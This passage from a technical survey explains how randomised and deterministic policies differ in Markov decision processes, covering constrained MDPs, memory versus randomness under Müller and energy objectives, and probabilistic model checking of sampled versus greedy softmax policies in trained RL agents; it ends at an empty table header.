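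Omega-regular objectives are specifications on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check, and parity conditions can express all of them. Main and Randour credit Etessami, Kwiatkowska, Vardi and Yannakakis with showing earlier, in 2008, that the achievable probabilities for these objectives form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Deterministic policies with finite memory reach the corners.

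Other payoffs can produce infinitely many corners. In a slightly simplified version of another example by Main and Randour, an agent receives a silver coin every day until it switches permanently to gold coins. Silver loses half its value with each day of waiting, and gold loses a quarter. Switching after r days gives gold worth 4 · (3/4)ʳ and silver worth 2 − 2 · (1/2)ʳ, and every r gives a different corner. The agent can reach each of these corners only by counting to r and then switching with certainty, so randomising cannot replace the counter.

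### Budgets on average

Constrained MDPs are a widely used special case in which the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping one or more expected costs within given limits. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, cites it for the result that linear programming finds an optimal randomised policy in polynomial time.

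The linear program does not search for the policy directly. Its unknowns are state-action frequencies: x(s, a) is the share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. In the version with a discount factor γ below 1, later steps count for less, and the step at time t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. If μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and δ(s′ | s, a) again denotes the transition probability, the program is:

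maximise Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a), summed over all states and actions, subject to

- Σₐ x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) · μ(s′) + γ · Σₛ,ₐ δ(s′ | s, a) · x(s, a) for every state s′,
- Σₛ,ₐ cₖ(s, a) · x(s, a) ≤ Bₖ for every budget k = 1, …, K,
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The first condition requires the time spent in a state to equal the time that flows into it. Rewards and costs are linear in the frequencies, so the problem is easy to solve. The policy's probability of choosing an action in a state is the frequency of that action divided by the total for the state: π(a | s) = x(s, a) ÷ Σ_b x(s, b). In states that the agent never visits, the policy can be anything.

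If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with at most as many positive unknowns as constraints, not counting the non-negativity constraints. With n states and K budgets, there are n + K constraints. If the agent visits all n states, each state has at least one action with positive frequency, so at most K other frequencies are positive. States that the agent never visits drop out together with their constraints. The resulting policy therefore makes at most K randomised choices, where a choice between two actions counts once and a choice among three counts twice. Keith Ross proved such a bound for long-run average costs in 1989, and Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz proved one for discounted costs in the 1990s. With no budget, K is zero and the policy is deterministic.

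A navigation problem in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) shows this clearly. An agent has two tasks. One is to visit A and then B, and the other is to reach C. The linear program returns a policy that randomises in a single state. Raising the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.6 changes only the action probabilities in that state.

The simplest case is a single decision. A safe action has reward 2 and cost 0, a risky one has reward 10 and cost 1, and the expected cost may be at most 0.3. A deterministic agent has to choose the safe action and gets 2. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its expected cost is p and its expected reward is 2 + 8p. The best choice is p = 0.3, which gives an expected reward of 4.4.

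Many learning algorithms find such mixtures by maximising reward minus λ times cost, where λ is an adjustable weight. In the example, the risky action is better when λ is below 8 and the safe one when it is above 8. No value of λ makes a deterministic agent incur a cost of exactly 0.3, so the algorithm raises λ a little each time the cost is above 0.3 and lowers it each time the cost is below. λ then hovers around 8, and the agent takes the risky action in about 30 percent of the rounds.

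*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) applies this method to rewards and constraints measured as long-run averages. In each round, the algorithm uses a model estimated from samples to compute the best deterministic policy for the current weight on the constraint. It returns all these policies, and the agent draws one at random and follows it forever. With one constraint, an optimal mixture needs at most two policies, but the algorithm may return many more. Meeting the constraint exactly takes more data than meeting it approximately. The number of samples needed to meet it exactly roughly quadruples when the margin by which the best available policy satisfies the constraint is halved, and Wei and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable.

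Even when the budget is met exactly here, it is met only on average over the random draw of a policy. Suppose the decision above recurs every day and a company has 100 robots. If it draws a policy once for each robot, about 30 robots take the risky action every day and the rest never do. If each robot instead makes a new draw every morning with the same probabilities, its average daily cost almost surely approaches 0.3. The expected cost is 0.3 either way, so an engineer who cares about individual robots has to state the budget differently.

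### Budgets on every run

If the budget of 0.3 in the single decision must hold on every run, the agent can only take the safe action, because the risky one always uses 1. The gain from 2 to 4.4 then disappears. Randomising doesn't help the commuter either if she must never be late. She may mix the first three policies in the table, but no such mixture is faster on average than "two trains, then cycle", which takes 27.81 minutes.

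McMahan distinguishes two budgets of this strict kind. An almost-sure budget limits the total cost at the end of every run that has positive probability. An anytime budget also limits the running total after every step. The two differ when some costs are negative. Suppose a car has 10 litres of fuel and needs 12 to reach a petrol station, where it would take on 5. Its net consumption of 7 litres meets an almost-sure budget of 10, but it violates the anytime budget because it runs out of fuel before reaching the station.

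*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* handles the stricter version by adding the cost so far to the state, a device that returns below for language models.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) then reduces the problem to an ordinary MDP in which the agent may take only actions that cannot push the total over the budget. This resembles the deletion test for safety, with "over budget" as the bad state. The new MDP has a single objective, so a deterministic policy is optimal, provided it can depend on the running total. However, the new MDP can be very large, because the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

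### Computing deterministic policies

Designers may want a deterministic policy even when a randomised one would earn more reward. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. However, finding the best deterministic policy under a budget is NP-hard, whether the budget must hold on average, almost surely or at all times. McMahan lists the same result for chance constraints, which limit the probability of exceeding a budget. The problem is hard even when the environment has no randomness, because it includes the knapsack problem as a special case.

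Suppose a traveller may pack 10 kilograms and considers three items in turn:

| Item | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | 12 |
| B | 5 kg | 9 |
| C | 5 kg | 9 |

The best deterministic choice is B and C, with a value of 18. With many items, no known method finds the best combination quickly in every case. If only the expected weight must stay within the limit, the problem becomes easy. The traveller packs items in order of value per kilogram and randomises whether to take the first one that does not fit. She always takes A and takes B with probability 0.8, for an expected weight of 10 kilograms and an expected value of 19.2. She randomises one choice for one budget, as expected from the linear program. On 80 percent of her trips, however, the suitcase weighs 11 kilograms, which is over the limit.

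McMahan's algorithm finds nearly optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time. It looks for the policy that uses the least budget while earning at least a given reward. The state includes the reward still to be earned, called the demand, which the algorithm divides among the possible next states whenever the agent acts. The number of possible demands can be huge, so the algorithm rounds them. Rounding affects only the reward, so the policy stays within its budget, and it earns at most ε less than the best deterministic policy. The method works for a single budget that must hold on average, almost surely or at all times, if the rewards are not too large. It does not extend to chance constraints or to several budgets, for which McMahan notes that even approximation is provably hard. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound on the algorithm's running time by 128.

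In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues train a randomised policy for continuous actions, such as motor torques, by adding noise to a controller's actions or parameters, then switch the noise off to make the policy deterministic. They prove that their algorithm converges to the best deterministic policy that meets the expected-cost constraints, under assumptions that include gradient domination, which roughly means that the learning signal vanishes only near an optimum. They compare it with an earlier method by Rozada and colleagues that learns a deterministic policy directly. The earlier method handles one constraint and needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁸ samples to come within ε of the optimum, so halving the error takes about 262,000 times as many samples.

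With discrete actions, removing the randomness after training can make a policy exceed its budget. If the budget in the single decision is 0.6, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.6. The corresponding greedy policy always takes it and so uses 1.

### Checking a mixture one policy at a time

An agent that draws a policy once from a finite list is easy to certify. Let the list contain deterministic policies σ₁, …, σₘ with positive weights w₁, …, wₘ. The probability that the agent violates a specification is

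w₁ · P(violation under σ₁) + … + wₘ · P(violation under σₘ).

No term is negative, so the sum is zero exactly when every term is zero. The mixture is therefore almost surely safe if and only if every policy on the list is, regardless of the sizes of the weights. A verifier can check the policies one by one with methods for deterministic policies. If a policy has finite memory, the verifier can check its safety by searching its induced Markov chain for a path to a bad state. The formula holds for any specification, so the same reduction works for requirements such as "eventually reach the dock".

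Testing the mixture as a whole is much less reliable. If one policy on the list always fails and has a weight of 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 independent trials have about a 37 percent chance of missing it. A verifier who checks each policy on the list will find it.

The agent must keep to the policy it has drawn. Suppose a robot reaches a fork where the corridor on the right ends at a staircase. One policy turns left and then always drives forward, while another turns right and then always stands still. Both are safe, because the first never enters the right-hand corridor and the second stops before the stairs. But a robot that draws again at every step may turn right under the second policy and then drive down the stairs under the first. Redrawing is harmless if, in every state that survives the deletion test, both policies choose only actions that pass it, including in states they would never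 reach on their own.

Over a fixed number of steps, a softmax policy is also equivalent to a mixture of finitely many deterministic policies. But the mixture includes every deterministic policy, because the network gives every available action a positive probability after every history. The softmax policy is therefore almost surely safe only if no sequence of available actions could lead to a bad state within those steps.

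## An agent without memory that must keep visiting two places

For a single objective, an agent with enough memory never needs to randomise, but an agent without memory may have to. Suppose a patrol robot has to visit two places, A and B, infinitely often. At its hub, it can take action a, which leads to A, or action b, which leads to B. From either place, its only action takes it back to the hub.

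| Policy at the hub | Does the robot visit both places infinitely often? |
|---|---|
| Always the same action | Never |
| Alternate between a and b (one bit of memory) | Surely |
| Toss a fair coin each time (no memory) | Almost surely, but not surely |

If the robot chooses by tossing a coin, it has missed one of the places after n choices only if all n tosses came out the same. This has probability 2 · (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is 1/2 after two choices and about 1 in 500 after ten. The same reasoning applies from any later visit to the hub, so the robot almost surely returns to each place, however often it has already been there. But it does not surely succeed, because it could still go to A every time. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) uses a very similar example to show that randomness can make up for missing memory.

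The coin need not be fair. If the robot picks b with probability 1/1000, it still visits B infinitely often almost surely, although it makes 1,000 trips per visit to B on average. Randomising saves more memory when there are more places to visit. With ten places, a deterministic robot needs ten modes, one for each possible next place, while a robot that picks a place uniformly at random needs no memory but takes about 29 trips on average to visit all ten.

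Flipping a coin works only because the requirement has no deadline. A requirement with a deadline, such as "never skip B more than five times in a row", is a safety specification. The alternating robot surely meets it, but the robot with the fair coin almost surely violates it eventually.

### Müller objectives

The robot's requirement is a Müller objective. Such an objective is a list of sets of states, and a run satisfies it if the set of states that the run visits infinitely often is on the list. Here the list contains only {Hub, A, B}. A list with the two sets {Hub, A} and {Hub, B} would instead require the robot to eventually stop visiting one of the two places and keep returning to the other.

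Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger proved in *Trading memory for randomness* (2004) that memoryless randomised policies are optimal in MDPs for all Müller objectives. No policy, even one with memory, satisfies such an objective with higher probability than the best memoryless randomised policy.

End-components, in which an agent can move around forever, help to explain this. Suppose the states of an end-component form a set on the list. If the agent picks uniformly among the actions that are certain to keep it inside, it almost surely visits every state of the end-component infinitely often. Outside these end-components, the agent only has to maximise its probability of reaching one, and a memoryless deterministic policy can do that. If two overlap, the agent ranks them and in each state follows the policy for the highest-ranked one that contains the state. It can then only move up the ranking,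 so it eventually settles in one.

Parity conditions are a special case in which memoryless deterministic policies are optimal in finite MDPs, as *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) notes. So no choice of priorities for Hub, A and B can express the patrol requirement. A designer can express it by making two copies of each state, one for when A is due next and one for when B is, but the copies then store the same information as the bit of memory. In MDPs with infinitely many states, some parity objectives require infinite memory, and the paper shows that finite memory is not enough even with randomisation.

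### What a coin cannot replace

Randomness cannot replace memory when a requirement must hold surely, meaning on every run. Suppose a memoryless randomised policy surely meets the requirement. Fixing one action from its support in each state gives a memoryless deterministic policy. Every run of this new policy was already possible under the original, so the new policy surely meets the requirement too.

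Energy objectives, which require that a running total never fall below zero, raise a similar difficulty. Suppose each trip to A adds one unit of charge to the robot's battery and each trip to B uses one. A robot that alternates, starting with A, never runs out. If it chooses each trip by a fair coin flip, trips to B will almost surely outnumber trips to A by any given margin at some point, so the battery runs out whatever its initial charge. Favouring A lowers the risk but cannot remove it as long as b has positive probability. *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-dimensional Quantitative Objectives* (2012) concludes that randomness cannot in general replace memory under energy objectives, even without an opponent.

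Müller objectives depend only on which states recur forever, and the theorem does not cover requirements about the states visited along the way. For example, one bit of memory is enough for a robot that has to visit A exactly once, but a memoryless robot fails with probability one because it either never takes action a or almost surely takes it infinitely often. The theorem also does not cover objectives about the overall distribution of states, such as those in *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which depend on how spread out the distribution is. For these objectives, memoryless randomised policies can succeed where memoryless deterministic ones fail, but policies that also keep track of the time can do even better.

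Some combinations of objectives require both memory and randomness. An example in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) is like the decision of an employee who chooses every morning whether to stay in her job or leave for good. Both staying forever and leaving must have positive probability. If she leaves with a fixed positive probability each morning, she almost surely leaves eventually, and if that probability is zero, she never leaves. So she has to toss a coin on the first morning and remember the result. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) has a similar example in which the probability of staying must lie between 0.1 and 2/3.

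Randomisation is less able to replace memory when the agent faces an opponent. For games that also involve chance, Chatterjee and colleagues proved in the 2004 paper that memoryless randomised policies suffice for winning almost surely if the list of winning sets is upward-closed, meaning that adding states to a winning set gives another winning set. In *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* (2009), Horn determined how many memory modes a randomising player needs in the worst case for each Müller condition.

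Horn's running example has four colours, a to d, painted on the states. Colours a and b must recur forever, and d may recur only if c does. To count the modes, Horn arranges sets of colours in a tree with the set of all colours at the top. Below each winning set are its largest losing subsets, and below each losing set are its largest winning subsets:

- abcd (winning)
  - bcd (losing)
  - acd (losing)
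  - abd (losing)
    - ab (winning)
      - a (losing)
      - b (losing)

A deterministic player needs four modes, one for each of the sets bcd, acd, a and b at the ends of the branches. A randomising player can use a single mode for all the ends that hang from the same winning set, because random moves eventually produce the colours that each end lacks. This leaves two modes, one for bcd and acd and one for a and b. *Optimal Strategy Synthesis in Stochastic Müller Games* (Chatterjee, 2007) gave an earlier bound of three modes for this condition. Horn's count cannot be improved, because for every condition there is a game that requires that many modes. The count also implies that for every Müller condition, at least one of the two players saves no memory by randomising.

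A randomising player may need more memory against an opponent than in an MDP. Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, consider a player who must keep her long-run average reward above zero and also satisfy a parity condition. In an MDP, a memoryless randomised policy is optimal, while a deterministic one may need exponentially many memory modes. Against an opponent, even a randomising player may need as many modes as there are even priorities. The difference is larger when there are several average rewards. In one such game, the opponent makes k binary choices and the player has to copy them so that her losses cancel out. She needs 2ᵏ modes to win almost surely, even if she randomises, although memoryless randomised policies suffice for the same kind of objective in MDPs.

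### States that look alike

An agent may also lack information because two states are aliased, meaning that its sensors cannot tell them apart. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) give an example with two aliased states in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. It can be pictured as a robot that moves between two identical-looking rooms, one with its door on the left and the other with its door on the right. If the robot turns towards the door, it earns a reward R and passes into the other room. If it turns the wrong way, it loses R and stays where it is.

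A memoryless deterministic robot always turns the same way. At best it gets through one door, and then it faces the wall forever. A robot that tosses a fair coin has an expected reward of zero at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total expected rewards are:

| Policy | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Always left or always right, from the better room | −8R |
| Fair coin | 0 |
| Alternate left and right, from the worse start | 8R |
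| Turn towards the door, if the robot could tell the rooms apart | 10R |

Increasing R can make each of these gaps arbitrarily large. Randomising recovers part of what the robot loses because of its poor sensors, and one bit of memory recovers most of the rest.

Unlike at the hub, the exact probabilities matter here. If the robot turns left with probability p, it spends a share 1 − p of its time in the room with the door on the left, because it leaves that room more quickly the larger p is. Its average reward per step is therefore

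(1 − p)(2p − 1)R + p(1 − 2p)R = −(1 − 2p)²R.

This is zero for a fair coin, −0.04R for p = 0.6 and −0.64R for p = 0.9. If p is above 1/2, the greedy version of the policy always turns left and loses R at almost every step.

Singh and colleagues also show that, under partial observation, there may be no memoryless policy that is best for every observation, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every state. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Michael Littman proved that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard.

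The problem is harder still if the agent cannot tell that time has passed. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (Cristau, David and Horn, 2010) describes a player who must stay at the first of two junctions and leave at the second, but observes nothing. Always staying and always leaving both fail, so tossing a coin once to choose between them fails too. If she tosses a fair coin at each junction, she succeeds with probability 1/4. She cannot make both tosses at the start instead, because she would not know which result to use at each junction.

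### Probabilities that fade

At the hub, any fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1 is good enough. This changes if the probability can vary over time. Suppose the robot chooses b on its nth visit to the hub with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so with probability 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on, and otherwise chooses a. Both actions always have positive probability, as they do with the fair coin. Yet the probability that the robot never visits B is

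(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16)… ≈ 0.58.

The expected number of visits to B is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so the robot almost surely visits B only finitely often and fails its task.

Now suppose it chooses b with probability 1/(n + 1) instead. The probability that it does not go to B on any of the visits from m to N is

m/(m + 1) · (m + 1)/(m + 2) · … · N/(N + 1) = m/(N + 1).

For every m, this tends to zero as N grows, so the robot almost surely returns to B after every visit m, and hence infinitely often. It also almost surely visits A infinitely often, because it always chooses a with probability at least 1/2. Trips to B are rare, though. About 13 are expected in the first million trips, and the expected number of trips before the first one to B is infinite.

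If the choices are independent, the Borel–Cantelli lemmas imply that the robot almost surely chooses b finitely often when the probabilities of choosing it have a finite sum, and infinitely often when the sum is infinite. The support is the same in both cases, so it does not determine whether the robot keeps choosing b, although it does determine whether a policy is almost surely safe.

The rule matters when software learns by trial and error. Singh and colleagues note that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, finds the best policy in an MDP only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The agent does this if its exploration rate falls like 1/n, where n is the number of visits to a state, but it almost surely stops exploring if the rate halves on every visit.

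A probability that shrinks over time can also be useful. Suppose each trip to B costs one unit, and the robot must visit both places infinitely often at a long-run average cost of zero. If it chooses b with a fixed positive probability p, its average cost is p rather than zero. If it chooses b with probability 1/(n + 1), where n counts the trips, it almost surely succeeds. A deterministic robot that goes to B on trips 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on surely succeeds. Both policies need infinite memory to count the trips. According to Dantam and Mayr, spacing out costs in this way is why optimal policies can need infinite memory when the average reward only has to be at least zero.

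### Fixed policies and hidden modes

A memoryless policy on finitely many states uses only finitely many probabilities, so its positive probabilities cannot shrink towards zero over time. At the hub, if b has probability p > 0, the robot misses B on n visits in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero. In a larger MDP with m states, suppose the agent is in a set of states that it cannot leave and from each of which it can reach B. Let q be the smallest positive probability of any step in the induced chain. From any state in the set, the agent reaches B within m steps with probability at least qᵐ. It therefore misses B for k successive stretches of m steps with probability at most (1 − qᵐ)ᵏ, which also tends to zero.

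Main and Randour apply the same argument to finite memory when the agent starts in a fixed mode and updates its mode deterministically. The history then determines the mode, and with finitely many modes there is again a smallest positive probability. So if b has positive probability after every history, the agent almost surely chooses it eventually.

The argument fails if the agent draws its mode at random and keeps it hidden. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before its first trip. After heads it always goes to A, and after tails it tosses the coin again at every visit to the hub. An observer who has seen k trips, all to A, should assign probability 1/(2(2ᵏ + 1)) to B being next, which gives 1/4, 1/6, 1/10 and 1/18 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. A visit to B always seems possible to the observer, yet with probability 1/2 the robot never goes there. A verifier who includes the mode in the state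 can see this, because b has probability zero in the mode that follows heads.

For this reason, Main and Randour classify finite-memory policies by where they randomise: in the choice of the starting mode, of the actions or of the next mode. Each combination in the table can produce behaviour that the combination in the last column cannot:

| What the robot randomises | Example at the hub | Cannot be reproduced by randomising only |
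|---|---|---|
| Actions | A fair coin at every visit | the starting mode |
| Starting mode and actions | The robot with the hidden first toss | the actions |
| Next mode | After every trip to B, the robot makes at least one trip to A and may never return to B, though a return always seems possible after that | the starting mode and actions |
| Starting mode | One toss decides between "always A" and "always B" | the next mode |

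The third example is impossible with deterministic updates. Each return to B rules out a mode in which the robot would never have gone back, and without random updates such modes cannot become possible again, so the robot would run out of them. The fourth is impossible for a robot with a fixed starting mode and deterministic actions because its first trip is predetermined. A robot that randomises its next mode together with either its actions or its starting mode can reproduce every finite-memory policy.

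### Growing histories

An agent whose behaviour depends on its whole history may have no smallest positive choice probability, because each new history can bring a smaller one. Its choices also need not be independent, so the Borel–Cantelli rule for independent choices does not apply directly. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) proves a test for language models, which write a text one symbol at a time until they produce an end marker. For the robot, the test uses the probability pₙ that it chooses b on visit n given that it has not done so before, averaged over all such histories according to how likely they are. The robot almost surely visits B at least once if and only if pₙ equals one for some n or the sum of pₙ over all n is infinite.

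To show that the robot visits B infinitely often, it is enough to find a lower bound on the probability of b that depends only on the number of visits, holds after every history and has an infinite sum over visits. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) uses such a bound, which depends on a text's length but not its content, to show that a language model almost surely stops.

A softmax policy meets the condition if its scores are bounded. With two actions, the probability of b is 1/(1 + eᵍ), where g is the score of a minus the score of b. If both scores always lie between −10 and 10, g is at most 20 and b has a probability of at least about 1 in 485 million after every history. The robot then almost surely visits B infinitely often, though the visits may be very far apart. If the scores are unbounded, the outcome depends on how fast g grows. If g is ln n on visit n, b has a probability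 of 1/(n + 1), and the robot almost surely keeps returning to B. If g grows by about 0.69 per visit, the probability of b roughly halves each time, and the robot almost surely stops visiting B eventually.

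## A trained network that is safe when greedy and unsafe when sampled

A softmax policy with bounded scores keeps returning to both of its places because it never stops trying either action, even if one is dangerous. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) calculated how much this affects safety for three trained networks. They compared the policy that samples its actions from the network with the greedy policy, which always takes the network's most likely action. In a climbing game, the greedy policy collided with an obstacle with probability 0.0 and the sampled policy with probability 1.0.

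### Why a softmax layer never rules out an action

In state s, the network computes a score z for each action. The softmax layer turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(zₐ) ÷ Σ_b exp(z_b), summed over all available actions b.

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every available action has a positive probability, which training can make small but not zero. If one of two actions leads by 5 in score, the other has a probability of 0.7 percent, and a lead of 20 reduces that to about 2 in a billion. Single-precision arithmetic rounds the smaller probability to exactly zero once the lead exceeds about 104, but standard training is not designed to produce such leads.

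The policy gives every action positive probability because it uses softmax, not because it is randomised. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining values add up to one. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the two on the scores 2.5, 1.8, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and −1.0. Softmax gives all seven options positive probability, from 0.49 down to 0.01. Sparsemax gives the first two options probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, and the other five exactly zero.

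Such policies can also be optimal. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) adds a particular bonus for randomness to the reward and shows that the best policy is then a sparsemax distribution. However, sparsemax removes the actions with the lowest scores, which are not necessarily the unsafe ones. If the robot on the ramp earns more for arriving quickly, rushing may have the highest score.

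Many training algorithms need a randomised policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, among those whose exploration is built into the policy. The agent samples actions, and the algorithm makes the ones that turned out well more likely. The question is what happens if the agent keeps sampling after training.

### Building the chain from the network

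Gross and Spieker used PPO to train one network for each of three small games:

- In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road with traffic. The game ends when it gets across or a car hits it.
- In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall and has to dodge falling objects. Each level is worth one point.
- In Avoidance, an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles and earns 100 points for every step without a collision.

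The method requires a finite MDP of the game and a memoryless policy. It treats the network as a black box, so the number of layers and neurons does not matter. It has three steps:

1. Starting from the initial state, the program asks the network for its action probabilities. It keeps every action with positive probability, adds all states to which these actions could lead, and does the same for each new state until no new ones appear.
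2. It weights the transitions by the action probabilities, which gives the induced Markov chain.
3. It passes the chain to Storm, which computes the probability of the event in question.

Storm is a model checker, a program that computes properties of probabilistic models. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) provides a tutorial.

Gross and Spieker illustrate the first two steps with four positions, A to D, and the actions "up", "down" and "wait". At A, the policy goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. The probability of "wait" is therefore zero, and the program drops it. Going up leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8. This adds 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06 to the chain's probability of moving from A to B, and 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.24 to its probability of moving from A to C. With an ordinary softmax layer, "wait" would have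 a positive probability, so the program could never drop it.

For the greedy policy, the program follows only the most likely action in each state. The earlier tool COOL-MC works this way, so it verifies the greedy version of a network even if the network was trained to randomise. The more recent paper *COOL-MC* (2026), which verifies a policy for managing stocks of blood platelets, also builds the chain from a single action per state, as does *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026). Both papers' results hold for an agent that acts greedily and do not carry over to one that samples.

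Gross and Spieker also gave Storm each game without any policy. Storm then computes the highest probability that any policy could achieve:

| Event | Greedy policy | Sampled policy | No policy (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the chicken gets across | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Freeway: the chicken turns back to its starting position | 1.0 (21 states, 0.5 s) | 1.0 (272 states, 6 s) | 1.0 (272 states, 0.07 s) |
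| Crazy Climber: the player ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: the agent collides in fewer than 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2 s) |

In Freeway and Avoidance, the greedy and sampled policies give the same results to the precision reported, and both often fail. The chicken fails to cross three times in ten, although some policy always succeeds, and the agent in Avoidance usually collides. Crazy Climber is the only game in the table where the greedy policy may be almost surely safe, and sampling reverses that result. The figure of 0.0 may be rounded, so proving almost-sure safety would also require showing that no path in the Markov chain induced by the greedy policy leads to a collision.

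The two policies behave differently in Avoidance despite their equal probabilities. The state counts fit a five-by-five grid, on which an agent and two obstacles have 25³ = 15,625 possible arrangements. The sampled policy reaches all of them, but the greedy policy reaches only 25² = 625, as it would if the agent stayed in one cell while the obstacles moved around it.

The probability of 1.0 in Crazy Climber is expected for a memoryless policy with full support in a finite game without a time limit. If a collision remains possible from every reachable state, it happens almost surely, by the same argument as for the robot that keeps visiting B. But it need not happen soon, and late in training this network averaged about 76 points per episode, at one point per level.

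### A safety question that does not involve the network

In every row of the table, the sampled policy reaches exactly as many states as the model with no policy. Gross and Spieker write that the model without a policy has more states and transitions, but in their figures it has more transitions only, such as 385,024 against 270,336 in Crazy Climber. The sampled policy's Markov chain probably has fewer transitions because it merges actions that lead to the same next state, while the MDP lists them separately.

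*Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) explains why such state counts coincide. Gross compared ordinary networks with policies that run on simulated quantum circuits. The resulting chains were the same size, because both kinds of policy give every action a non-zero probability, and they differed only in their probabilities. In Frozen Lake, a game where an agent crosses ice with holes in it, the agent walked along the top edge into a particular hole with probability 0.124 under the quantum policy and 0.061 under the ordinary one.

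As with a fixed number of steps, an unrestricted softmax policy is therefore almost surely safe only if no sequence of available actions can lead to a bad state, in which case every policy is safe. The network's weights do not affect whether the policy is safe, so a verifier can check this from the MDP alone. For Crazy Climber, this check took 0.4 seconds, whereas building the chain from the network took 22 minutes.

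The weights do determine the size of the risk. Suppose the agent has a probability of 0.001 of taking a fatal action at each step, whatever happened before. It survives n steps with probability 0.999ⁿ:

| Steps | Probability of at least one fatal action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

An agent risks a fatal action only in states where one is available. If it is in such a state on one step in twenty, it faces the danger 50 times in 1,000 steps. With a 0.1 percent chance of sampling a fatal action each time, the total risk is about 5 percent.

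To keep the risk below 1 percent over 1,000 exposures, the probability of a fatal action must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 at each exposure. With one safe action and one fatal action, the safe action's score must be about 11.5 higher, and each tenfold increase in the number of exposures adds only 2.3 to this lead. Training can therefore reduce the risk to a level that an engineer who tolerates a small risk would accept, provided the lead is large enough in every dangerous state, including those that were rare in training.

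Small changes to a policy can add up in the same way. In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) start from a base policy that violates the specification with probability at most ε per episode, then train a faster policy that makes each action at most α times as likely as under the base policy (for continuous actions, the limit applies to probability density). Over T steps, the new policy violates the specification with probability at most ε · αᵀ. In their navigation experiment, with ε = 0.009 and T = 21, this bound reaches 1 when α is about 1.25. The bound is very cautious, since upper estimates of the violation probability from 1,000 test episodes stayed near 0.025 over the same range of α.

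Limiting the ratio also preserves exact zeros, because α times zero is zero. If the base policy were almost surely safe, a policy limited this way would be too, for any α. But Cloete and colleagues estimate ε from about 10,000 sampled episodes, and no finite sample can show that a probability is zero. At their confidence level, even 10,000 episodes without a violation would only show that ε is at most about 0.0016.

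### Making the most likely action safe

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) considers a network that has learned one task safely and must now learn another while staying safe in the first. An engineer marks an action as unsafe in a state if it could lead to a bad state in the next step. A state with at least one unsafe action is called safety-critical, and the method assumes that every such state also has a safe action. The deletion test for almost-sure safety would then delete nothing, and an agent that takes only safe actions stays safe forever.

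SafeAdapt uses the total probability P that the network gives to the safe actions in a state. If M actions are safe and P is above M/(M + 1), the most likely action is safe. This is because the safe actions have an average probability above 1/(M + 1), so at least one of them exceeds this value, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/(M + 1). With three safe actions out of four, the threshold is 0.75.

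The method then looks for a range around each network weight such that P stays above the threshold in every safety-critical state as long as all the weights are within their ranges. To check this, it propagates the ranges through the network layer by layer, which gives a lower bound on P. It makes the ranges as large as it can, then trains the network on the second task with PPO. After every update, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end of that range.

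Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake with ten random seeds. The second task had its holes in different places. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard method against forgetting, penalises changes to weights that mattered for the first task:

| Training on the second task | Safety-critical states handled safely in the first task | Safe episodes in the first task | Success in the second task |
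|---|---|---|---|
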